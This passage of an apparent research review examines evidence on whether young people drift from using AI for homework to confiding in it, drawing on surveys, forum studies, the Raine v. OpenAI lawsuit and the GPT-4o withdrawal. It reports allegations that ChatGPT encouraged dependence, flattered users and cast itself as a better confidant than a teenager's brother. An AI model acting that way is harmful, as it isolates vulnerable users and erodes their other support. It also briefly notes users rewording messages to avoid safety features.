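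Going without AI for a month would be hard for 20% of the children who use it and 42% of those who use it daily. This is a poor measure of emotional dependence, because the survey's definition of AI included search summaries, writing aids and image generators. Some of these children would mainly miss the help with their work. Of those who use AI for schoolwork every day, 28% find it difficult to start or finish homework without it.

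### Why estimates run from 3% to 72%

Other surveys give very different figures for how many young people confide in AI. They cover different countries, ages and dates, but much of the variation comes from differences in the questions they asked.

Estimates of how many young people confide in AI can vary widely even within a single survey. The Jed Foundation (2026), which works to prevent suicide among young people, surveyed more than 5,500 students at 21 American schools and school districts enrolled in its programmes. In its preliminary results, nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. Nearly a third had used it for advice on relationships or solving problems, and just over one in ten talked to it for companionship. The highest figure could include students who were stressed about an essay and asked a chatbot to fix the introduction, without confiding anything.

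Press accounts make JED's survey harder to interpret. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), JED's final report found that 90% of the students had used a chatbot, whereas the preliminary figure for using any type of AI was four in five. NPR also reported that nearly two-thirds use chatbots "both for schoolwork and as companions", or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That could mean that two-thirds of students do both, or that two-thirds do each, in which case the share doing both could be as low as one-third. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) puts the share at four in five teenagers in its headline summary, the same as JED's preliminary figure for using AI at all. JED's separate figures for each use are safer to rely on.

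Surveys that ask about mental health find lower rates of chatbot use. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that just under a fifth had sought mental-health advice from chatbots. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents in England had turned to chatbots for mental-health support, mostly alongside other help. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a friend may not think of this as mental-health support.

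In a Pew Research Center survey, 12% of American teenagers said they had used chatbots for "advice or emotional support", according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). TinyEYE's *Teens, AI chatbots and school-based support* reports that 16% had used them for casual conversation. In a much larger study of 39,761 Canadian pupils in four Ontario school boards, 21% had turned to a chatbot for help with feelings or advice about relationships with friends, family or others, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*.

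Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reports the highest figure: 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions at least once, and 13% used them daily. The 72% figure depends on what counts as a companion. Maheux's *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* says the survey covered general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT as well as products such as Character.AI, and counted role-play, casual chat and practising social skills along with disclosing emotions. A third of the teenagers used companions for social interaction and relationships.

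| What the survey counted | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning to a chatbot for mental-health support | Adolescents in England (Sandle) | Nearly 3% |
| Choosing a chatbot first to discuss feelings | Americans aged 9 to 17 (Common Sense Media) | 5% |
| Using a chatbot for advice or emotional support | American teenagers (The Star) | 12% |
| Ever seeking mental-health advice from a chatbot | Americans aged 12 to 21 (McBain and colleagues) | 19% |
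| Turning to a chatbot about feelings or relationships | Ontario pupils (University of Ottawa) | 21% |
| Ever discussing feelings or problems with any AI | Americans aged 9 to 17 (Common Sense Media) | 32% |
| Using AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Students in JED's programmes (The Jed Foundation) | Nearly 60% |
| Ever using an AI companion, broadly defined | American teenagers (Common Sense Media) | 72% |

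The 32% is the 37% of AI users from the 2026 survey, recalculated as a share of all children.

In the first fortnight, the student with the maths exam would not count anywhere in this table. The night before her test, she would count as using AI when stressed. By the end of October, she would also have discussed her feelings and her family with the AI, but she might still say no to a question about mental-health advice, and she would probably name a friend as the person she would go to first.

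### Ever and every month

McBain and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, asked a similar question a few months earlier, in February and March 2025 (Psychiatric News, *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots*). The results of that survey are in HealthDay's *13 percent of US teens, young adults use generative AI* (2025), and those from November are in Gotkine's *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (2026). The last two rows of this table follow from the first two.

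| Americans aged 12 to 21 | Early 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had sought mental-health advice from AI | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Of those, sought it at least monthly | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| At least monthly, as a share of everyone | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Less often, as a share of everyone | 4.5% | 11.0% |

The number who had tried confiding in an AI assistant rose by almost half, but the share who did so every month stayed about the same, so all the growth was among occasional users. Some of them may go on to confide regularly, and others may have tried it once and lost interest.

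The question may have changed too. According to TechTarget's *More kids use AI chatbots for mental health. What's the doc's role?*, the later survey asked about times when people felt "sad, angry, nervous or stressed", while HealthDay's account of the earlier one mentions only sad, angry or nervous. Adding stress would bring in many students who turn to a chatbot only around exams.

People may also hide this kind of use. In the November survey, 63.3% of those who had sought advice had told nobody, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI*. Common Sense Media recruited children through their parents, so some may have worried that a parent would see their answers, whereas the Ontario pupils answered anonymously at school. Adults also have reasons to be discreet, since more Americans think chatbots hurt than think they help people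 who use them for social and mental-health support (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Pew).

### School use and AI friends

The best-known survey result on schools and AI friendship seems to fit closely with the idea that people drift from using AI for tasks to confiding in it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, surveyed 1,000 high-school students in 2025. The more ways students said their school used AI, the more likely they were to agree with statements such as "I know someone who considers AI to be a friend", the survey report's co-author Elizabeth Laird told NPR in a story carried by KUNR (2025). They were also more likely to say they knew someone who considered AI a romantic partner.

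If students often drift from using AI for practical tasks to confiding in it, more students should confide in AI at schools that use it more. CDT's result fits this prediction. But CDT measured how much the school used AI and what students knew about others, so the result cannot show that any one student made this shift.

A question about acquaintances also inflates the numbers. In the CDT survey, 42% of students said that they or someone they knew had used AI for mental-health support, companionship or escape from real life, according to Briefly's *Classrooms embraced AI*. Suppose that only 5% of students do this, and that each student knows about the habits of ten others. The chance that at least one of the 11 does it is:

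1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43

The survey could therefore produce a figure of 42% even if only one student in 20 uses AI this way. The true share could be higher, because friends tend to resemble each other and many students would not know what their friends do. Landymore's *An Astonishing Proportion of High Schoolers Have Had a "Romantic Relationship"* reported the 42% as students' own use, but answers to the survey question cannot show that.

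The link between school use and AI friends could have several ordinary explanations. Students who pay attention to AI will notice more of it both in lessons and among their classmates. Schools that use AI heavily may have better-equipped students who also use it more at home. Students who talk about AI in class may hear more about each other's habits. Briefly also reports that only half of the students used AI for schoolwork, while 73% used it for personal purposes, so at least 23% used it only for personal purposes. Those students cannot have moved from schoolwork to personal use unless they had since stopped using AI for schoolwork.

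The Ontario study is better evidence because it measured both uses in the same pupils. Those who used AI a lot for schoolwork were more likely to use it for emotional reasons. Drift from schoolwork to emotional use could produce this pattern in a single survey, but so could some pupils being keen on AI in general, having fewer rules at home, or being older.

### Troubled before or troubled after

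Young people who confide in AI have worse mental health on average than those who do not. In the Ontario study, 57.7% of pupils who used AI for emotional support had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of other pupils. If these figures apply to the whole sample, about 35% of pupils with serious problems had turned to a chatbot about their feelings or relationships, compared with about 14% of those without.

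Those two percentages are consistent with selection, since pupils in difficulty were more than twice as likely to confide in AI. But nearly two-thirds of the pupils with serious problems had not done so, so difficulty alone is not enough to make pupils confide in AI. Serious problems were about twice as common among pupils who confided in AI, but 26% more common after the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, use for schoolwork and whether pupils felt they mattered to others. Much of the original gap is therefore associated with those other differences. However, the adjustment could hide an effect of the chatbot, because if confiding in AI makes pupils lonelier and loneliness harms their mental health, adjusting for loneliness removes part of that harm from the estimate.

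Other surveys found similar patterns. *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a University of Bath study in which students with the lowest well-being were the most likely to rely on AI. *AI can be a bridge to care* (The Jed Foundation) describes a survey of Americans aged 13 to 24. Of those who had used AI for their mental health, 65% said they had nobody they trusted to confide in, and 69% had used tools that were not designed for mental health. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help were two to three times as likely to have used AI for this purpose. These answers directly support selection, the explanation that people turn to AI because they lack other help, although some people may give that reason because it sounds better than habit.

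Loneliness only partly explains why children confide in AI. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. Among AI users, 45% of lonely children had discussed their feelings with it, as had 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. The overall figure was 37%, which implies that about half of the children who had confided in AI were rarely or never lonely. These children may have had other troubles, or AI may have relieved their loneliness, but they do not fit the simple explanation that lonely children are the ones who turn to AI.

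None of these surveys can show whether loneliness or AI use came first, because each measured both at the same time. Two sixteen-year-olds might both report that they use AI for homework, talk to it about their parents and feel lonely. One may have been lonely for years, downloaded the app for company and later used it for homework. The other may have started with homework, got into the habit of talking to the AI at night and then seen less of her friends. Kayla Anderson, who led JED's research, makes the same point about her own data, in which students who used AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts.

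Many of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had not noticed that their use of the assistant had changed, so asking people what they first used it for would be unreliable.

### What children typed

Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, studied what children typed, so the findings did not rely on recall. The data came from 3,363 young people in the United States whose parents had installed Aura, a monitoring app with an optional keyboard that records what a child writes. An AI model sorted the text by theme, with human checks. The study analysed 42,355 units, each covering one child's use of one app on one day.

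Children used AI as a practical tool on 62% of these days and talked to it as they would to a friend on 6%. They used general-purpose apps mostly as tools, though every theme also appeared in ChatGPT use. Practical use was often the only theme in a day. This suggests that moving from homework to confiding within one day was fairly unusual, but children could still have made that shift over weeks, and a brief remark about nerves might not have been counted as a theme. Children wrote more words on days that included emotional support than on days of practical use, so counting days understates how much they wrote in personal conversations.

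The sample included only children whose parents monitored their phones and who had the keyboard switched on, and some may have been careful about what they typed. The keyboard also missed school laptops, where children do much of their homework, and could not record the chatbot's replies. Six of the nine researchers work for Aura. Unlike surveys, however, the records include the date of each entry. Some children used AI on only one day and others on as many as 247. The published analysis groups the entries by theme, age and app, but researchers could also use the dates to look for gradual changes over months.

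### Following the same young people

Maheux told NPR that preliminary data suggest a two-way link, in which troubled children seek out AI and the AI may make their troubles worse. Her team at North Carolina has also studied chatbot use for companionship among middle schoolers, who are roughly 11 to 14, in one state, but had not published the results by the end of October 2026. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports tentative signs of the same two-way pattern in adults. Neither finding shows whether using AI for homework help leads to using it for company.

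Studies now under way may come closer to an answer. A team at Arizona State University is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners and will follow them for 18 months, according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026). The team will study how many kinds of digital interaction affect their relationships, mental health and schoolwork. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey every year with new children each time, so it will be able to track whether confiding becomes more common, but not which children start doing it.

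Comparing trends is, for now, the closest thing to a test of whether homework use leads to confiding over time. The share of American middle-school, high-school and college students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December, according to RAND data in eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026). During much the same period, the share of young people seeking mental-health advice from AI every month stayed at about 8%. If homework use quickly led many students to confide in AI regularly, that share should have risen. The comparison is loose, because the two sets of surveys covered somewhat different groups and mental-health advice is only one form of confiding. It is also weak evidence about slower changes, because most of the new homework users were in middle and high school, and a child who starts using AI for homework at 11 may have nothing to confide in it until 14.

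## What users' accounts and court cases describe

Surveys and company logs rarely capture the moment when someone who uses an assistant for tasks starts to confide in it. People who have gone through this change describe it on forums and in interviews, and a few families have described it in court. Their accounts show the order of events and how each step felt. But people mostly tell such stories because something happened to them, so the accounts tend to leave out those who have used ChatGPT for years for tasks such as spreadsheets and never confided in it.

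### Relationships that began with a task

One large set of accounts comes from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum where more than 27,000 members discuss their relationships with AI. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts, written between December 2024 and August 2025. Of these posts, 10.2% described a relationship that had begun unintentionally and 6.5% described one the writer had deliberately sought. The paper's summary links the whole 10.2% to productivity use, but its detailed results link only 6.6% to it.

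| How the relationship began | Share of all posts | Share of posts that gave an origin |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentionally, in total | 10.2% | 61% |
| From practical tasks | 6.6% | 40% |
| From entertainment | 1.8% | 11% |
| From curiosity | 1.5% | 9% |
| Deliberately, in total | 6.5% | 39% |
| To find a relationship | 2.3% | 14% |
| To relieve loneliness | 1.2% | 7% |
| For therapeutic support | 1.1% | 7% |

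Most posts did not describe how the relationship began, so the last column covers only about 250 posts. In roughly 100 of these, the user traced the relationship to practical tasks. This is good evidence that practical use sometimes leads to a relationship, but it does not show how often, because the forum attracts people who already have one.

Suppose a million people start using an assistant for tasks and 10,000 start using it to find company. If one in 1,000 of the first group and one in ten of the second end up in a relationship with it, the two groups contribute equally:

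1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000

The forum would then contain about as many relationships that began with practical use as relationships that people sought deliberately, which matches its actual mix. Yet people looking for company would be 100 times as likely to end up in a relationship.

The percentages are also approximate because an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the posts. The researchers compared its labels with those of a second model, GPT-5-nano, and found moderate agreement. Where each model had to pick one category, their answers had an average correlation of 0.516, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Where they could pick several, their choices overlapped by about half, as when one model labels a post with loneliness and emotional support and the other chose those two labels plus two more. Differences of a tenth of a percentage point, such as the one between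 practical and deliberate beginnings, are too small to be meaningful at this level of agreement.

Reddit's software gave the researchers only the top-ranked posts, which tend to be the ones members liked. This matters most for the results on well-being. In total, 25.4% of posts showed a clear net benefit and 3.0% a clear net harm, but about seven in ten gave no basis for judging either. People whose relationship with an AI ended badly also have little reason to stay in a forum that welcomes such relationships. Even so, 9.5% of posts acknowledged emotional dependency.

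ChatGPT or another OpenAI system appeared in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. General-purpose assistants can fill a romantic role that their makers did not advertise. ChatGPT does not necessarily have more romantic users than Replika, since Replika's users have their own forums.

The stories themselves better show how the change happens. One member had not been looking for a companion, and had worked with an AI called Mac for several months on creative projects, problem-solving and poetry. Another opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, then began adding emoji, thanks and terms of endearment, and finally gave the assistant a name. In this second story, the user took each step and the assistant went along with it.

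Pataranutaporn and colleagues noticed that members tend to introduce themselves by stressing that they never sought an AI companion, and some add that they have family, friends and a fulfilling job. These statements may be true, but members also face ridicule from outsiders, and an accidental romance is easier to defend than a deliberate search for one. Some people who went looking for company may therefore remember or present the relationship as accidental.

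The study gives little evidence of whether these members were already lonelier than other people. It describes 72.1% of users as single, but that category also includes everyone whose post did not mention a partner.

### Use that grew and use that faded

Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 adults from Reddit forums about AI companionship for *Interpersonalized Affordances*, previously titled *Intimate Strangers by Design*. Some used companion products, and others used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

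The participant who had created a character for help with a new healthcare job said their conversations moved beyond work because people who talk every day eventually talk about other things. The same happens between colleagues, and it resembles Small's finding that people often confide in whoever is there. It requires regular contact but no particular memory or warmth. However, this participant had given the tool a character from the start, which made it more like a colleague than a plain assistant would have been.

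Another participant began with simple requests, such as asking for a cookie recipe. Their use then "snowballed" until Copilot, Grok and ChatGPT were all helping with what they called their emotional workload. The participant had started after seeing an advertisement for AI companionship, so the recipe request may have been a way to try out something they already had in mind, rather than a trivial task that drifted into emotional use.

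Two other participants described their use fading. One became less involved with a companion after getting married, though they still liked to check on it, as if it were "a little zoo that lives in my computer". Another had stopped giving the AI personas because they no longer needed them to process their feelings. A third was still using Claude to cope with a stressful period but planned to stop afterwards. These three, like the participant who gave up a therapy chat after six months, described use that followed their needs, as selection would predict. If the products kept people using them regardless of need, cutting back would have been harder.

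These accounts cannot show how common fading is. The researchers recruited people who had used AI companions repeatedly or for a long time, so people who tried one twice and lost interest would not have qualified. Participants also had to recall how they began, sometimes up to five years earlier, so some of the reasons they gave are probably guesses.

### Attachment and schoolwork in teenagers' posts

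Namvarpour and colleagues, who developed their theory of reciprocity from teenagers' Reddit posts, took 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. They began with 895,600 posts in 260 communities and searched them for words related to attachment, distress, isolation and overuse. They then used an AI model to identify posts whose writers were probably aged 13 to 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's selections were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have selected. Nobody verified the writers' ages.

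The largest group of posts, 1,730 of the 3,930 (44%), concerned the moral, social and academic harm from dependence. Because the study looked for posts about problems, this share is not an estimate of how many teenagers have them. The main Character.AI forum supplied 57% of the posts and the main ChatGPT forum only 14%, so most of the evidence is about a companion product.

Within those limits, the posts describe several experiences of attachment. Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrased the posts to protect the people who wrote them. One person valued being able to get support without waiting for permission, an appointment or another person to be free. Another kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable, and a third had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though it would hurt the chatbot. But attachment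 did not always replace people. Another person practised romantic conversations with an AI and then found the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings.

These posts mention schoolwork mainly as something the chatbot displaced. One poster used it almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and time with people. The researchers sorted the posts into seven groups, none of which was about moving from homework help to confiding. This is only weak evidence that such moves are rare among teenagers, because the researchers did not search for them and few people use Character.AI for homework. The study therefore cannot be used to support the claim that homework help leads to confiding, even though it covers teenagers, schoolwork and attachment.

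### Memory as something to protect

People write most vividly about a chatbot's memory when it fails. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had a deep conversation with a companion called Lior and found the next day that nearly all of it was gone. Teenagers described repeatedly reminding a character of the same facts. Some wrote biographies for their characters, saved prompts, or copied old conversations into a new account. One thought a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same companion.

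Adults on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI have developed similar techniques for ChatGPT. One member advised others to ask the AI for a detailed description of its style, save it and paste it into the custom instructions whenever the style drifted. Another recommended telling the assistant when a reply sounded too sterile and praising it when the tone was right. About 13% of the posts discussed memory and continuity, and 15% discussed customisation and personality.

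In these cases, people became attached first and then built up the assistant's memory. A study that compared users with rich and empty memory profiles would therefore find more attachment among those with rich profiles, even if memory had never caused anyone's attachment.

The accounts also help explain why memory had so little effect in the trials. Kirk and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues tested memory with people who were new to the chatbot, and measured the results after days or weeks. The forum members, by contrast, had months of shared history to lose. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees, who had lost someone they loved, found it comforting when the chatbot occasionally mentioned that person, because they were no longer alone in remembering. A five-day trial is unlikely to produce that feeling. Memory may help sustain a bond much more than it helps start one, but nobody has tested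 this by turning off the chatbot's memory for randomly chosen users who are already attached.

People often give other reasons for first turning to an assistant. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions about using language models for emotional support. They single out four attractions: the models are always available, anonymous and non-judgmental, and using them does not burden anyone. They caution that people who post on Reddit may not represent other users.

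### Raine v. OpenAI

The most detailed public account of a user going from homework help to confiding in an AI assistant comes from a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* gives their account of his use of ChatGPT. What follows are one side's allegations, though the lawyers support many of them with quotations from his chats.

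According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. He asked about geometry, chemical symbols, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs. He also asked about universities and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to a career in medicine. In October he used ChatGPT to study California's driving rules, and by November he was discussing music, martial arts and Japanese comics with it.

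Late that autumn he asked ChatGPT why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad. It explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. He told it that his dog and his grandmother had recently died, and later that he saw life as meaningless but loved his family and wanted them to be happy. By then, the family alleges, ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist". He later told it about suicidal thoughts. According to the complaint, his use rose from less than an hour a day in December to nearly four hours a day by March, and 67% of his conversations included mental-health themes.

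The quoted messages support this order of events, and the lawyers on both sides can check them against the full record, but the reasons for it are more open to dispute. The family's lawyers write that Adam started sharing his feelings after months in which ChatGPT made clear that it was "more friend than search engine". Yet in the first personal message they quote, he asked for an explanation of something he did not understand, as he had with his schoolwork. He may have been responding to ChatGPT's friendly manner, but he may also have been turning to it because it had explained his schoolwork.

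### The features the family blames

The family blames five features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used: memory, human-like language, constant agreement, replies that prolong conversations, and availability at any hour. They allege that OpenAI designed these features to foster psychological dependence.

ChatGPT's memory was on by default and Adam left it on. The complaint alleges that the software stored his values, tastes and beliefs, built a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" of him and used it to keep him engaged. It allegedly recorded that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". Until perhaps the last days of his life, however, ChatGPT's memory was still the early list of saved facts. Even a short list can matter, since short profiles made several models much more agreeable in Jain and colleagues' tests. To show that the list mattered here, the lawyers would need to identify replies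 that used a stored fact and trace what Adam did next.

The allegations about human-like language include phrases such as "I'm here for you", which imply that someone is present and cares. More seriously, when Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT allegedly answered that his brother knew only the side that Adam chose to show him, whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend. If the quotation is accurate and in context, ChatGPT was presenting itself as a better confidant than his brother.

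Of the five features, human-like language has the most support from trials, mainly from Kirk and colleagues' work on friendliness. But the participants were adults who used the model only briefly each day, and the average effect on how much they relied on it was small.

To support the claim about constant agreement, the complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died, so the admission does not describe the version he used. Earlier versions may well have had the same fault to a lesser degree, as tests of GPT-4o by Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues suggest.

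The family also blames changes in OpenAI's rules. Until May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm. It then issued a new document, the Model Spec, which instructed ChatGPT to give people in distress a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025, and the complaint links this revision to a steep rise in Adam's use. The rise is hard to interpret because the complaint compares his use in December or January with his use in March or April, which doesn't show whether the rise began before the revision. His distress was also growing during those months.

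### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI at first offered the family its sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In its November 2025 court response, the company called the death a tragedy but argued that it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that, by his own account to the chatbot, he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it.

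OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI's point about earlier risk factors is an argument for selection, and the family's own complaint partly supports it. The complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. If so, ChatGPT did not create the need he brought to it, because his trouble began years before he used it.

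Adam had apparently lived with these thoughts throughout the weeks in which he asked ChatGPT about geometry and driving rules, so the thoughts alone do not explain why he began to discuss his feelings with it when he did. They also do not show how its replies affected him. Even if ChatGPT did not cause his problem, it could have made it better or worse.

The number of times ChatGPT pointed him towards help is also hard to interpret without the full record. The complaint alleges that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. A hundred referrals spread evenly across those conversations would mean something different from a hundred that came early and then stopped.

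### Similar suits

By early 2026, Adam's case was one of at least twelve in California's state courts. On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four over the suicides of people aged 17 to 48 and three on behalf of people who had survived what the lawyers call AI-related delusional disorder. The lawyers petitioned to have the courts handle these cases together with the Raines', stating that all eight involve GPT-4o (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

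Eight suits blame the same features, but this reflects a shared legal theory as well as what happened to each person, so they are not eight independent findings. The petition lists the features in almost exactly the words of the Raine complaint, and the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations behind the petition, had helped prepare the original version of that complaint. According to the petition, the Raine suit drew largely on a 2024 case against Character.AI. The lawyers therefore carried over part of their argument from a companion product to a general-purpose assistant, which is a normal way to build a legal case.

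The petition's summaries also describe the harm in each case but not what the person first used ChatGPT for, so they don't show whether the other seven people moved from tasks to confiding, as Adam allegedly did, or confided from the start.

Other suits involve homicide. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on the first suit to connect a chatbot with a homicide, in which an estate represented by Edelson also sued Microsoft. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a case alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

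In the state courts, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on 3 February 2026 to group the Raine case with eleven others, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. Murphy put all twelve on hold until a judge was assigned to manage them, so no jury had heard any of the evidence by then.

Even a verdict would not establish whether assistants turn ordinary users into confiding ones, because a jury would decide only whether OpenAI was legally responsible for one person's death. Finding the design defective would not show how many other teenagers had moved from homework to private troubles, nor would clearing the company show that Adam's use had never changed. The twelve cases also cannot show how common such changes are among hundreds of millions of users, because families sue after the worst outcomes.

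The evidence behind a verdict could still help researchers. The petitioners expect to collect terabytes of electronic records and question at least 20 company employees. In the Raine case, the records could include the boy's conversations with ChatGPT from his first geometry questions onwards, the facts it stored about him, and the replies that used those facts. His family could describe what was happening at home and at school. Researchers studying how people come to confide in assistants have rarely had all this evidence for even one person.

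## Changes to the products and legal definitions of a companion

When a company changes its assistant, millions of people get the new version at about the same time, whatever is happening in their lives. This makes product changes rough natural experiments. Nobody keeps the old version for comparison, though, and outsiders mostly see complaints, which come from the people who minded the change most.

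### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users got no transition period, and their old GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). Within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal. He wrote in a post that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that removing models so suddenly had been a mistake (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2025, *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry*).

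Many protesters described a personal loss. One Reddit user wrote that "4o wasn't just a tool for me" and credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. The post had 10,000 upvotes when Platformer quoted it in *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X in the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate.

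Emotional use was also prominent in complaints on the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found it in at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 (30.5%), but puts it at only 1.8% of overall ChatGPT use, citing Chatterji and colleagues. The difference reflects who complained more than how people used ChatGPT, because someone who had lost a confidant had more reason to post than someone who noticed a small change in spreadsheet formulas.

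Removing GPT-4o separated a model's manner from its memory, which rarely happens in ordinary use. Users' saved memories and old chats were still there, so GPT-5 had much of the same information about them. Some users still felt that someone in particular had gone. One, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". This fits Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which friendliness affected people's sense of a relationship much more than memory did. OpenAI did not make the opposite change, which would have kept GPT-4o and erased what ChatGPT knew about its users.

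### Why people wanted it back

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to sort them. Of these, 22,879 included an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count under two headings.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
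| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |

Shared history, the reason closest to memory, came last of the six. This ranking may understate how much memory matters, because people had less reason to protest about something they still had. When they did mention shared history, they also mentioned trust or the relationship 63% of the time.

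The table also shows that attachment was only one reason for the protest. Paying customers objected to losing a choice they thought they had bought. Only 31 posts described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced", but Lai found that these were more than three times as likely as most others to make claims about rights and no more likely to express grief. A count of protest posts therefore overstates the number of people who had lost a confidant.

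Users defended the warm model mainly by describing what it did for them. According to Windows Central, Altman recalled users saying that nobody had ever supported them before and that no parent had ever told them they were doing a good job. Some conceded that the model's constant encouragement might harm other people, but said it had been good for their own mental health. If those accounts are accurate, they suggest a selection effect, in which people who already lack support turn to the chatbot, because these users lacked support long before ChatGPT existed.

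*Large Language Lovers* (2026), which interviewed 13 people in relationships with AI, complicates that reading. About half of them described past trauma. None had set out to find a romance with an AI. Three relationships grew out of practical tasks such as job applications, and four out of creative ones such as writing. These people may already have had an unmet need, but they did not choose the assistant to meet it.

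Some users preferred the new model. One respondent in the same study thought GPT-5 had made a companion clearer and "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Others moved their companions to rival services or changed how they wrote to avoid triggering safety features. These disruptions rarely ended a relationship. This could mean people's needs outlast any one product, or that months with GPT-4o had created a bond strong enough to survive its removal.

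### Was the new model colder?

A test of OpenAI models did not find the later ones less empathetic than GPT-4o, although users had called GPT-5 cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested models including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini on 14 scripted emotional conversations, running each one five times. An automated judge gave GPT-4o an average of 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, which was not a significant difference. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In a scenario about a 17-year-old who self-harms, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

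The protesters may still have noticed a real change. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o for most of them, and the researchers instructed every model to "be warm", which could hide a difference in the models' default manner. The first author's company also makes the scoring tool, and nobody has yet checked its scores against human experts' scores. The tool did not score humour or spontaneity, which two of the people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* missed in GPT-5. The crisis results matter more for the argument over GPT-4o, because a model can feel like the best listener a person has ever had and still fail to detect that the person is in danger.

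### Distress after the change

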